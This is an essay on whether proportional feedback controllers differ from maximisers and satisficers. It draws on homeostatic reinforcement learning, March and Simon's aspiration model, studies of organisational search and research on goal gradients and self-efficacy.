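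They then proved that an animal that maximises this reward also minimises its deviation from the set point, provided that it discounts the future. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water. It can go from 4 to 2 to 0, or it can first get thirstier and go from 4 to 6 to 0. The rewards are 2 and 2 on the direct route, and −2 and 6 on the detour. Both add up to 4, so without discounting the animal has no reason to avoid the detour. If the second reward counts for only 90% as much, the direct route is worth 3.8 and the detour 3.4. In general, for routes that end at the set point,

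total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total drive,

where D₀ is the drive at the start, γ is the discount factor (here 0.9), and both totals are discounted. When γ is less than 1, the route with the highest reward is also the one with the least drive.

Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals need to discount future rewards to stay healthy. But this need comes from defining reward as a change in drive. If the animal's reward at each step were instead the negative of its drive, the direct route would score −2 and the detour −6 without discounting.

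The proof shows that two goals are equivalent, not that two rules are. An agent pursuing either goal may do things that a purely proportional controller would not. Keramati and Gutkin use an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance, when their error was still zero, whereas a controller responding only to the present error would have waited until their temperature fell.

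A controller could do this too if the signal raised its set point. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge such a theory but think it allows only reflexes such as shivering. Their own theory predicts that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when it gets the signal.

They propose another test, in which the food or drug delivered per lever press suddenly drops from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram. Their model predicts a brief burst of pressing before the animal settles into a new rate, while the older feedback models they simulated predict an immediate switch. But the models also differ in aim, because their agent tries to stay as close as possible to the set point, while agents in the older models try to stay above it. A burst would therefore be evidence against the older models without showing whether their aim or their rule was wrong.

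Overeating shows how easily a maximiser and a controller can produce the same behaviour. To explain why animals eat rich food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus, T, to the reward from each helping. If drive is the square of the error and a helping contains K units of nutrition, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With K equal to 1 and T equal to 4, the animal eats as if its set point were 2 units higher. Nobody could tell from what the animal eats whether it likes the taste of the food or has a higher set point.

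In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) extend the idea to human goals. They argue that an animal must work out for itself how rewarding something is, because nothing in nature gives it a score the way a video game gives one to a program learning to play. They suggest that people form set points for things like wealth, health and status, and that an outcome has value if it brings them closer to those points. In their example, a student decides to become a lawyer and then takes steps that reduce the distance to that goal, rather than comparing every possible future to find the most rewarding career.

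This saves her a great deal of search, but she still has to choose law over medicine and know that passing her exams will bring her closer to law school, and knowing how far she is from a goal isn't enough for either.

As preliminary evidence, Juechems and Summerfield describe an experiment in which participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Participants tended to add whichever animal they had fewer of, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance. But the participants' pay depended on the smaller of the two numbers, so someone who cared only about money would also have tried to balance them. Juechems and Summerfield accept that not all behaviour reduces a distance. For example, hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value, and people buy shoes on impulse.

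Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) make the connection between set points and maximising more exact in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, where they write the goal of staying near a set point as an expected value to maximise. In one example, an agent collects apples while keeping a running count, and its score is highest if the count finishes at zero. It collects three apples if the count starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. The starting count works like a reference value, although the agent is a maximiser. They also show that the reward Keramati and Gutkin designed follows from a general recipe. The recipe works only for goals that are the expected value of some function of the total outcome, and only if that function meets a condition on discounting.

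*Reward Bases* combines the two kinds of agent differently. It models how animals learn separate values for food, water, salt and so on. The animal chooses between actions by ordinary maximising, but one of the paper's suggestions is to weight each value in proportion to the distance from the set point. An animal short of salt would then seek it, and one with too much would avoid it.

### Gambles and detours

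A reader of Vaniver's essay asked how a controller would choose between gambles. Two options might each have some probability of creating lives and some probability of ending others, with different numbers and probabilities for each option. An agent with a utility function can calculate which option is better by averaging the function's values over the possible outcomes, but a controller that only subtracts a reading from a reference value cannot make this calculation.

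Vaniver sketched a controller that could choose between plans. Its state would be a probability distribution over outcomes, and its error would be the distance between that distribution and a target distribution. A simulator would predict the distribution for each plan, and the controller would switch whenever it found a better plan. But to rank two distributions it would need a mathematical function, which Vaniver acknowledged would be the utility function under another name. He also thought such a controller would favour the first plan it considered if no other was clearly better.

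A set point alone does not determine which function an agent maximises. Juechems and Summerfield mention birds that take risks at dusk to find enough food to survive a cold night. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of energy, and can have either 8 units for certain or an even chance of 4 or 12. If it minimises the expected square of its distance from 10, it takes the 8 and dies during the night, because the squared distance is 4 for the safe option and averages 20 for the gamble. If it maximises its chance of survival, it gambles. The two birds have the same set point, but they choose differently because they penalise missing it differently.

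Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent avoids risk for a similar reason. When its drive is suitably curved, a rare large deviation is worse than frequent small ones, so the agent learned to prefer steady payoffs to risky ones with the same average. This preference comes from the curve, which a bare proportional controller doesn't have.

Looking ahead raises a different difficulty, because an agent sometimes has to increase its error to remove it. A dog that wants food on the other side of a fence may have to walk away from the food to reach the gate. A controller that reduced its distance to the food at every step would keep pushing against the fence. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature. This helps it fight an infection and so reduces its total deviation over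 time.

In Powers's theory, a higher loop could solve the dog's problem by setting "at the gate" as a temporary reference value. But the system also needs information that the gate is there and that going to it will help. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* describes a design along these lines, in which needs grow with their errors, but the system is no longer a bare controller because it also predicts how much each possible course of action would reduce them.

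### Acting without a model

If a controller needs so many additions to match a maximiser, the case for it has to rest on what it can do without them. To control the tank, the maximiser needs weights on error and effort, the size of the leak, and the amount each unit of effort raises the water, and it also has to solve for P. The controller needs only a reading, a reference value and a gain.

The proportional controller also copes with some changes it has no information about. Suppose the pump weakens and delivers only half the water the agent asks for. An agent that had fixed its efforts in advance at 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on would end up 4 cm short. The controller keeps measuring the water level and pumping, so its error falls from 8 cm to 6, 4.5, 3.4 and so on. A maximiser that accounted for the weak pump would raise its gain from 0.5 to about 0.59, but this would reduce its total cost by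 less than 2%.

The controller can ignore only so much about the pump. If the pump became four times as strong, a gain of 0.5 would make the water level swing back and forth forever, and if someone connected the pump backwards, the controller would empty the tank. Keramati and Gutkin cite a principle from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In a controller this simple, the model is only a gain with the right sign and roughly the right size, so the controller needs little computation.

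A maximiser can also do without an explicit model. As Yoshida and colleagues explain, most studies of reinforcement learning with set points have used agents that start with no information about their bodies or where to find food. These agents learn which actions are rewarded, but they need a lot of experience to do so. Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 simulated agents for 1,500 trials each, starting 30 units from the set point and moving one unit at a time. On average the agents reached the set point, but at least one strayed 61 units from it on the way, whereas a controller with a gain of the right sign would have moved straight there.

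The controller's advantage disappears when nobody knows which action reduces the error. Keramati and Gutkin complain that in the older feedback models a hungry animal's response is to "go eat", with no explanation of how it finds food in an uncertain world. A controller can simply turn on a pump when water is low, but a hungry animal in a forest has to search, remember or learn.

### Applying the three tests

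In the tank without a leak, a proportional controller with a gain of up to 1 behaves exactly like a maximiser with the right weights, so the two models are the same on the test of behaviour in a single situation. They differ on the test of information and computation, since the maximiser needs more of both. They also respond differently when circumstances change, as the table shows for a controller with a gain of 0.5 and a maximiser with q = 1 and w = 2, assuming that the maximiser knows about each change.

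| Change | Maximiser asks for | Controller asks for |
|---|---|---|
| None | half the error | half the error |
| Effort costs four times as much | 30% of the error | half the error |
| The pump delivers half of what the agent asks for | 59% of the error | half the error |
| The tank leaks 1 cm a minute | half the error plus 1 cm | half the error |

The proportional rule solves one maximising problem, and a controller keeps using the rule after the problem has changed. Vaniver was right that the controller is a separate kind of agent if we classify agents by what they compute. It is a maximiser only in the weak sense that some value function fits its behaviour, which is true of almost any behaviour.

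Vaniver conceded that controllers and maximisers can imitate each other, and a designer can indeed build such imitations. A controller with a simulator and a function for ranking distributions can weigh gambles, but it loses most of its simplicity. A maximiser with quadratic penalties can regulate a tank, but it needs the right penalties and an accurate model of the tank.

For a person or an animal, an experimenter could make each movement take more effort, for example by stiffening a joystick, and measure how quickly the gain changes. If people lower their gain as soon as they feel the difference, they are probably weighing accuracy against effort as they move. If the gain falls over days of practice, learning is adjusting a controller that does not itself factor in effort. If it never falls, a defender of the maximising account would have to claim that people don't mind the extra effort,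 and would need evidence of that besides the gain.

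## Whether proportional control restates satisficing

The commenter in the 2015 exchange thought a controller was a satisficer that brings its distance from a desired value down to a threshold. Such an agent acts until |r − x| ≤ h, where r is the desired value, x is the current value and h is the largest distance the agent will tolerate. If r is 20 degrees and h is 1, the agent accepts any temperature from 19 to 21.

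This removes one difference between the formulas. In the sun-warmed room, a satisficer that takes distance into account would start cooling at 23 degrees, as the controller did.

A household thermostat and a proportional controller still differ in effort. The thermostat runs the heater at its full 10 units whether the room is 2 or 10 degrees too cold. A proportional controller with a gain of 0.5 runs the heater at 1 unit in the first case and 5 in the second. The commenter's description fits both machines, so we can't predict from it how much power either will use.

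The proportional formula also contains no h. In the tank without a leak, an agent that tolerates an error of 1 cm would stop adding water once the level was within 1 cm of the target, but the controller keeps going. In the leaking tank, the controller settles 2 cm short of the target. Whether an observer calls this satisficing or failure depends on whether they would accept a 2 cm error.

One agent can use both rules. Engineers sometimes give a controller a dead band, a range of small errors that it ignores. The threshold determines whether the agent acts, and the gain determines how strongly. A proportional controller with a dead band is a satisficer in the commenter's sense, but that description omits the gain.

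### Search that grows with dissatisfaction

Satisficing theorists had already written down a gain by 1958. In their book *Organizations*, James March and Simon included a small mathematical model in which an agent searches harder the less satisfied it is. *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* (2019) reports that the book had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by August 2019. But Martin (2021) points out in *Das Allgemeine Verhaltensmodell von March und Simon* that hardly anyone has discussed the model.

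The model has four changing quantities: the reward the agent expects, R, its aspiration level, A, its satisfaction, S, and its rate of search, L. They are related as follows:

- S = R − A
- L = β(S* − S)
- dA/dt = α(R − A + a)
- dR/dt = g(L − b − cR)

Satisfaction is reward minus aspiration. The agent searches in proportion to the gap between its satisfaction and a desired level, S*. The last two equations give the rates at which aspiration and reward change. Aspiration moves towards the present reward plus a small margin, a. Reward rises if the agent searches more than b + cR and falls if it searches less. The other letters are positive constants.

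Martin prints the last equation with +cR, but the code in Martin's 2022 notebook has −cR, which must be the intended sign. March and Simon explained that an agent has to search at a rate of b + cR to keep its reward at R, and this follows from the equation only with a minus. With a plus, the model also has no stable resting point, whatever positive values the constants take, so a small departure from balance would normally keep growing.

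Suppose every constant is 0.5 and S* is 2. Aspiration stops changing when A = R + 0.5, so satisfaction must end at −0.5. The rate of search is then 0.5 × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. Reward stops changing when 1.25 = 0.5 + 0.5R, which makes R equal to 1.5 and A equal to 2. Here is how an agent gets there if it starts with a reward of 4 and an aspiration level of 2:

| Time | Reward | Aspiration | Satisfaction | Search |
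|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.77 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 3.00 | −0.34 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 2.83 | −0.71 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 2.41 | −0.62 | 1.31 |
| Long run | 1.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 1.25 |

At first the agent is as satisfied as it wants to be, so it doesn't search. Its reward then declines while its aspirations rise, and it soon becomes dissatisfied. It never becomes satisfied again, even though it ends up searching faster than it did when it was satisfied.

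### What the moving aspiration adds

The search equation has the same form as the proportional controller's rule, u = k(r − x). Since S is R − A, we can write it as L = β(A + S* − R), so the agent is a proportional controller of its reward with a reference value of A + S*. In the long run the reference value is 4 and the reward is 1.5, so the error is 2.5 and the agent searches at half that, 1.25. The agent needs this much search just to stay where it is, which keeps its reward below the reference value just as the leak keeps the tank below its own.

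But a bare controller has a fixed reference value, while this agent's moves with its aspirations. The aspiration level is in effect a second controller. It rises when satisfaction is above −a, which lowers satisfaction, and falls when satisfaction is below −a. Because these changes accumulate, this is integral action. The search loop pushes satisfaction towards 2, and the aspiration loop pushes it towards −0.5. Satisfaction settles at −0.5 because integral action leaves no offset, while proportional action does.

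So the agent's long-run satisfaction doesn't depend on how easily it can obtain rewards. Suppose b falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so that the agent needs less search to maintain any given reward. Its reward eventually rises from 1.5 to 2.3, but its aspiration level also rises, from 2 to 2.8, and it goes back to searching at 1.25. If its aspiration level stayed at 2, its reward would rise only to 1.9, and it would cut its search to 1.05. A controller with a fixed reference value therefore responds to easier conditions partly by making less effort, but the March and Simon agent doesn't once its aspirations have caught up.

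March and Simon set *a* above zero because they thought aspirations tend to creep up even when nothing else changes. They expected this to put organisations under "a continuous mild pressure toward innovation". The pressure comes from inside the agent, so a system made of negative feedback loops can keep striving without a rival. This striving doesn't maximise anything, and if *a* were zero, the system's satisfaction would settle at zero.

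Simon also suggested that aspirations might rise and fall at different speeds. Martin simulated this in an environment that alternates between good and bad times. When aspirations rose and fell equally fast, satisfaction varied between −1.25 and 0.25. When they rose 40 times as fast as they fell, it varied between −1.98 and −0.38, so the agent was dissatisfied even in the good times.

The model differs from a proportional controller when the agent has more than it wants. Above S*, the equation gives a negative rate of search, which makes no sense, but March and Simon wrote that search would cease there. A controller with too much water in its tank drains some to close the gap. The March and Simon agent instead keeps an unexpectedly large reward, and the gap closes as its aspirations rise until the reward no longer seems large.

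March and Simon also limited the model to agents that believe their environment is benign and whose searches usually succeed. They accepted that an agent without this belief might respond to dissatisfaction with aggression or withdrawal rather than search. The proportional formula has no such condition, so the hopeless rescue in the 2015 exchange would fit it but not March and Simon's account of search.

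Vaniver was therefore right about Simon's 1955 rule, which specifies when to stop but not how hard to search. He was also right to suspect that people who talk about satisficers often have something like a controller in mind, since Simon did three years later. "Proportioner" is a useful name for a part of the satisficing tradition that the usual definition omits, but it does not describe a new kind of agent.

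### Simon's servomechanisms and Ashby's machine

Simon knew control theory before he proposed satisficing. In *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (1952), he treated a factory's production of a single product as a servomechanism, a system that uses feedback to make its output follow a reference value.

Suppose a factory manager wants 200 units in stock, customers buy 40 a week, and each week the manager orders half the shortfall. These sales correspond to the leak in the tank. The stock settles at 120, where the shortfall is 80 and the manager orders the same 40 units that customers buy. The manager can remove the shortfall by adding expected sales to each order, as the maximiser did with the leak.

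In 1952 Simon constructed a cost criterion for comparing feedback rules or deriving the best one, as engineers later did with quadratic costs. He saw no conflict between a rule that works by feedback and a designer who chooses that rule by optimising. In the satisficing papers he described a person who lacks the designer's knowledge of costs. The two projects are compatible, and Simon's work on both doesn't show that he considered a satisficer to be a servomechanism.

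The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came closer to joining the two ideas. As Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Ashby described a machine whose goal is to keep certain "essential variables" within a desired range. When one leaves the range, the machine varies other things at random until the variable returns. In 1947 he built an analogue computer, the Homeostat, to demonstrate this.

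Ashby later recognised his mechanism as feedback, but its search works much like Simon's. The machine tries one setting after another and keeps the first that brings the essential variables back into range. Its changes are random, so their size is not proportional to the error. Powers's reorganisation has the same form. In both, a satisficing search finds the settings for a system that then regulates by feedback.

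How much Ashby influenced Simon is harder to establish. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an online page of notes on Simon's work, lists Ashby among his influences but gives no details. The similarity between their mechanisms suggests some influence, but ideas about feedback were spreading through several sciences at the time, and Simon could have learned them from the engineers whose methods he used in 1952.

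### When firms start looking

Richard Cyert and March applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They thought a firm has separate goals, such as for production, inventory, market share, sales and profit, and starts looking for something to change when it misses one. Researchers call this "problemistic" search. It ends when the firm finds an acceptable solution, so it is satisficing triggered by a missed goal.

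The firm's aspirations also change. *Aspiration Adaptation* summarises Cyert and March's view that these aspirations depend on the firm's earlier aspirations, how well it did against them, and how well its competitors did. March and Simon's equation for aspiration includes only the firm's own experience.

A firm that misses a target could search at a standard rate whenever it is below the target, as a thermostat would, or search harder the further below it is. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe the simpler kind of feedback, in which a firm becomes more likely to use a routine after it meets a target and less likely after it misses one. They add that researchers have left the underlying process largely unspecified. In March and Simon's equation, search increases linearly with the shortfall. But elsewhere in their book they predicted "a substantial increase in search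 behavior" at about the aspiration level, which would require a jump or a bend that the equation doesn't have.

An early field study, *Control as an Organizational Process*, examined how far the theory of self-regulating systems applied to one industrial plant. Feedback about performance and objectives strongly influenced how executives planned routine work and reorganised their own functions. The plant had many separate control loops instead of a central one, and they worked adequately for safety, where nobody could accurately forecast the results of a decision. A controller's ability to act without a model should help with this sort of problem. But we can't tell from one plant whether its managers' efforts were proportional to anything.

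Henrich Greve's 1998 study of American radio stations came closer. He looked at when stations changed format, such as from country music to news, which is risky because it may drive away existing listeners. He compared each station's audience share with aspiration levels based on its own past and on the other stations in its market. Stations became less likely to change format as their performance rose above the aspiration level. Performance made less difference below that level.

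The response was therefore graded and its slope changed at the aspiration level, but it was steeper above that level, where Simon's satisficer should have stopped searching. March and Simon's equation can accommodate some of this, because its agent keeps searching above the aspiration level until its satisfaction reaches S*. It doesn't explain why the response was flatter below the aspiration level. A failing station might have been unable to afford a new format, or its managers might have feared making things worse.

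Later work gives some support to these explanations. Audia and Greve (2006) studied factory expansion by shipbuilders and found that when performance fell below the aspiration level, small firms took fewer risks, while large firms took as many as before or more. A small yard may not survive a bad investment, so it has a reason to take fewer risks when it is performing poorly. A proportional controller does not account for this danger, and would need either a lower gain for small firms or a second loop to control the risk of bankruptcy.

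A graded curve across many firms also doesn't show that any one of them responds in a graded way. Suppose every station is a strict satisficer that changes format whenever it falls below its own aspiration level. The researcher has to estimate that level, and the true levels are spread evenly from 2 points below the estimate to 2 points above it. Of the stations that perform 1 point below the estimate, 75% will change format. At the estimate 50% will, and 1 point above it 25% will. The share that changes format falls in a straight line across this range, even though each station either changes format or doesn't.

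A format change either happens or doesn't, so studying it can't remove this difficulty. The amount a firm spends on research is a better measure of effort, but managers often set research budgets once a year and for reasons unrelated to a missed target. Firms that perform badly also have less to spend, so a firm whose budget doesn't grow in proportion to its shortfall may still be following a proportional rule with a low maximum effort.

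*Modeling managerial search behavior based on Simon's concept of satisficing* (Wall, 2021) cites an experiment by Stephan Billinger and colleagues (2014) as evidence that people adapt their search to feedback and search more widely when performance threatens to decline. This conflicts with the "hill-climbing" rule used in many simulations of managers, in which a manager accepts any change that improves performance and never one that lowers it.

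Wall simulated managers who instead followed Simon's rule and adjusted both their aspirations and the number of options they were willing to examine. When their problems were strongly interdependent, their aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes below zero, and they searched intensely.

March and Simon's equations can't produce repeated swings, whatever positive constants we choose. Aspiration may overshoot once, as in the table, before settling. The swings in Wall's simulation probably come from managers who adjust in steps and keep disturbing one another's results, much as a tank controller with too high a gain keeps disturbing its own results. So satisficers can be unstable in the way that controllers can, although their rule has nothing like a gain.

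### What each agent has to know

Simon's house seller only needs to know whether an offer is acceptable, not how far short it falls, so she rejects $14,800 and $13,500 alike. A proportional controller needs the size of the error, which requires a scale. For many things people want, such as a pleasant job, it is easier to say whether they have enough than how much is missing.

Like the hungry animal in the forest, a tenant may know the error without knowing what to try next. Learning that a flat is 10 square metres too small doesn't tell her which flat to view next, but she can view six flats a week instead of three. In a problem like hers, proportional control could govern how hard she searches, while an aspiration level governs what she accepts. March and Simon's model combines the two in this way, but it reduces the whole search to a rate and leaves out the individual options that Simon's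 1955 rule was about.

The combined agent should also respond differently when circumstances change. If the supply of good flats suddenly improves, a tenant with a fixed standard who searches in proportion to her dissatisfaction should search less. A tenant whose standard moves should slow down at first, then return to her old rate as she gets used to better flats. A tenant who follows only Simon's stopping rule will probably finish sooner, but the rule doesn't predict how many flats she will view in a week.

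To distinguish a threshold from a gain in firms, researchers would need a record of the same firm missing targets by different amounts, with the targets written down in advance. If its managers spend twice as many hours looking for solutions after a 10% miss as after a 5% miss, they behave like a proportional controller. If they spend the same number of hours after both misses and none when they meet the target, the thermostat is the better model.

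## Whether people's effort follows the size of the error

Comparing how hard someone works after small and large misses is also a way to test individual people. But the claim that people "proportion" their effort can mean several things. Take a student with a month to revise for her exams:

- If her effort follows the remaining error, she works hardest when she has most left to learn and eases off as she catches up.
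- If it follows difficulty, she works harder on a hard chapter than on an easy one, and gives up on a chapter that she can't understand or that isn't worth the trouble.
- If it follows payoff, she divides her time between subjects in proportion to the marks each has been earning her.
- If it stops at a target, she decides to read 30 pages a day and closes the book at the end of page 30.

A proportional controller follows only the rule about remaining error. The other three rules can look similar at first because they also make effort depend systematically on circumstances.

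### Speeding up near the goal

In the 1930s the psychologist Clark Hull timed rats as they ran down a straight alley towards food, and found that they ran faster as they got closer. Brown (1948) attached rats to a device that measured how hard they pulled. Rats that he stopped near the food pulled harder than rats he stopped further away. Psychologists call this pattern the goal gradient. A proportional controller of distance would do the opposite and reduce its effort as it got closer.

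Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for the same pattern in people, using a university café's loyalty card. Customers got a stamp for each coffee they bought and a free coffee after ten stamps. If they had bought coffee at a rate proportional to the number of stamps still missing, the wait between the ninth and tenth coffees would have been nine times as long as the wait between the first and second. In 949 completed cards, the wait instead fell by 20%, from about 3.3 days at the start of the card to 2.6 days at the end.

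Two results suggest that customers weren't just getting into the habit of drinking coffee. The 110 customers who completed a second card slowed down again when they started it. Their estimated waits between coffees were 2.2 and 2.1 days at the end of the first card, then 3.1 and 2.7 days at the beginning of the second. Kivetz and colleagues also paid 42 customers to carry a card that earned no free coffee, and these customers slowed down as it filled up.

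Completed cards are a biased sample, however, because customers who lost interest halfway never handed one in. The researchers therefore bought 73 cards from customers, however many stamps they had, for $4 and a small chance of winning $100. These customers did not steadily speed up. The goal gradient in the café therefore appeared among people who were going to finish, and does not show that getting closer to a free coffee makes everyone hurry.

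Kivetz and colleagues found a similar split on a website that gave people a $25 gift certificate for rating 51 songs, a task that took more than three hours. People who earned the certificate over several visits came back sooner and rated more songs per visit as they approached the 51st, while those who gave up had been slowing down.

A maximiser who discounts the future might also hurry near the end, because a reward is worth more when it is closer in time. To test this, Kivetz and colleagues gave 108 café customers either a card with ten empty spaces or a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped as a bonus. Customers with the ordinary card took 15.6 days on average to fill it, and those with the bonus stamps took 12.7. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, so discounting doesn't explain the difference. The researchers concluded that effort depends on the fraction of the original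 distance that remains, which was 10/10 for the ordinary card and 10/12 for the bonus card.

So people did respond to a proportion, but with the opposite sign from the controller's: the smaller the remaining fraction, the greater the effort.

In *Goals as Reference Points*, Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) had already proposed that people treat a goal as a reference point and experience falling short of it as a loss, and that each further step away from the goal hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of being n stamps short of a full coffee card is √n. Going from ten missing stamps to nine then reduces the pain by about 0.16, while going from one to none reduces it by 1. A person who weighs this relief against the cost of a coffee therefore has much more reason to buy the last coffee than an earlier one.

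This person is a maximiser, as was the agent whose squared penalties made it behave exactly like a proportional controller, but their penalties have different shapes. With a squared penalty, removing a centimetre of error lowers the penalty more when the error is large, so effort falls as the goal gets closer. With this person's square-root penalty, removing a centimetre lowers the penalty more when the error is small, so effort rises.

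The goal gradient has held up in at least one recent replication. Au and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting "Goals as Reference Points"*, repeated the work of Heath and colleagues and found strong support for the prediction that people are more willing to make an effort for a near goal than a distant one. The café data remain useful because it is easier for people to say they would make an effort than to make it.

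Approaching a goal may even have its own value. Ruan, Polman and Tanner (2024), in *The One-Away Effect*, found that people valued a loyalty card more when it was one stamp short than when it was complete, although the complete card could already be exchanged for a free coffee. They attributed this to the pleasure people expected from completing the card. A controller's formula includes nothing like this, since no state is better than zero error.

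One reason people in the tracking experiments behaved so much like proportional controllers is probably that they had to keep a cursor on its target, and going past it was as bad as falling short. Someone who accelerates all the way to the target will overshoot. A customer filling a coffee card cannot overshoot the tenth stamp, because an eleventh coffee counts towards the next card. Proportional control is a sensible rule for holding a value steady, but there is much less reason to use it for reaching a goal that cannot be overshot.

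A fixed gain is also too simple for people working towards a deadline. If the student has 60 pages left to read, she needs to read 6 a day with ten days left but 20 a day with three days left. Reading at the required rate is still a proportional rule, because her effort equals the remaining error multiplied by a gain. But the gain is 1 divided by the number of days left, so it rises as the deadline approaches. *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making* combines this required rate with separate effects of distance and time, and uses the combination to compare six theories of motivation. None of the earlier theories accounted for all the changes in motivation over time.

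### Closing gaps and creating them

A proportional controller also acts only when there is a gap between its target and the current state, and people seem to create such gaps deliberately. For example, a woman who has just run her first 10 kilometres signs up for a half-marathon. The psychologist Albert Bandura and the goal-setting researcher Edwin Locke made this a central objection to control theory. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), they argued that people first create a discrepancy by adopting a challenging goal and then work to reduce it, whereas control theory covers only the reduction.

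*Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* (1996) directly tested whether people only act to close gaps between their performance and their goals. Participants did several rounds of four intellectual tasks and could solve as many or as few problems as they liked. If they only closed gaps, they would have had no reason to aim higher than they had already scored. But it was not uncommon for them to aim higher, even after a great deal of practice.

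This result counts against a single loop with a fixed reference value, but not against Powers's hierarchy, in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. The runner may want to be fit by the summer, and entering the half-marathon creates an error at a lower level to reduce that higher-level error. March and Simon's searching agent also creates gaps, because its aspiration level keeps moving towards a point slightly above its present reward. The objection still has some force, because wanting to be fit explains the new goal only if we can measure how fit she wants to be before she signs up.

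*How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald et al., 2025) combined 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. People's belief in their own ability was an important link between their results and their new goals. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012) describes a theory in which large gaps between performance and goal change the goal by proportionately less than small ones. According to the same theory, people who enjoy an activity for its own sake raise their goals a lot after doing well and lower them only a little after doing badly.

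The effects of this asymmetry, which Simon had also suspected, can add up. Suppose someone learning the piano raises her weekly goal by 20 minutes after a good week and lowers it by 5 after a bad one. If good and bad weeks alternate, her goal rises by an hour and a half in twelve weeks, even though half of those weeks were bad.

Bandura and Locke also criticised a series of experiments by Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University. The experiments concerned self-efficacy, a person's belief in her ability to do something. Bandura held that self-efficacy improves performance, and he and Locke cited nine meta-analyses in support. Vancouver, following a prediction Powers made in 1991, thought it could sometimes make performance worse.

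Suppose a student wants a mark of 80, is prepared well enough for a mark of 50, and studies half an hour for every mark she thinks she is missing. If she judges herself correctly, she studies for 15 hours. If she is overconfident and thinks she could already get 70, she perceives an error of 10 marks instead of 30 and studies for only 5 hours.

*Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (2002) used the game Mastermind, in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours from the feedback on each guess. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students, who did worse in the next game. In a second study of 104 students, more confident players made more logical errors, apparently because they were too sure they had taken earlier feedback into account.

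Hundreds of studies had found that confident people perform better, and Vancouver's experiments did too. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver reports a correlation of .54 between players' average self-efficacy and their average performance. This is compatible with confidence reducing effort, because a good player is usually more confident than a bad one but may still get careless after a run of successes. To find out how confidence affects effort, researchers have to follow individuals over time as well as compare them.

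Bandura listed 20 faults in Vancouver's papers, of which Vancouver considers 15 false or mostly false and five true but trivial. Bandura dismissed Mastermind as a guessing game in which people cannot build on what they have learned. Vancouver has a good reply to the charge of guessing, since people would not differ reliably in skill at a game of pure luck. The objection about learning is harder to dismiss, because confidence may matter most when it keeps a person practising for months, and an hour of Mastermind is too short for that to happen.

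Vancouver and Kendall (2006) asked students in a real course, two days before each exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately. When a student's estimate was higher than usual for her, she planned to study less, and she did worse in the exam. However, a meta-analysis by Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo (2013) found that the average correlation between confidence and performance within individuals was positive, at .23, and that it shrank to .06 after allowing for people's steady improvement over time. On this evidence, a rise in someone's confidence usually does little to help or harm their performance.

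The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Vancouver points out that both theories predict that confident people accept harder goals and that harder goals lead to better performance. They disagree about what confidence does after a person has accepted a goal. *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance* combines the two stages in one simulation, which can produce positive, negative and null effects. That flexibility would be a weakness if researchers chose the effect after seeing the results, but the stages let them predict it in advance. Confidence should help when someone is deciding whether to try, and may hurt when she is deciding how hard to try.

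### Effort that matches the difficulty

Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008) found this two-stage pattern in a computer game where players had to click on moving squares. People with very little confidence made no effort. At some higher level of confidence their effort jumped, then declined as they grew more confident. If lower confidence is taken to mean a harder task, effort rises as the task gets harder and then drops abruptly to nothing.

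The psychologist Jack Brehm had reached the same pattern from a different starting point. His motivational intensity theory, which he set out with Elizabeth Self in 1989, assumes that people avoid wasting energy. They therefore make as much effort as a task demands if success is possible and worth that effort to them, and otherwise make none.

Suppose a prize is worth up to 6 units of effort to someone. If a task needs 2, 4 or 6 units, she puts in exactly that much, and if it needs 8, she puts in nothing. Doubling the prize doesn't change how hard she works at the easier tasks, but she will now attempt the one that needs 8. When she has no idea how hard a task is, she can't match her effort to it, and the theory predicts that her effort will depend on the size of the prize.

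Brehm's agent is the minimal-effort satisficer with a limit on how much effort it will make. It differs most clearly from a proportional controller when a task is impossible. Brehm's agent stops, while the controller keeps working because its error never reaches zero, and it works at full power if the error is large enough.

Psychologists have tested the theory mainly by measuring heart activity. When people try hard, the sympathetic nervous system makes the heart beat more forcefully, which raises systolic blood pressure and shortens the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and blood leaving the heart. Michael Richter, Annette Friedrich and Guido Gendolla (2008) gave people a memory task at one of four levels of difficulty. By both measures, people made more effort as the task went from easy to moderate to hard, but little when it was impossible.

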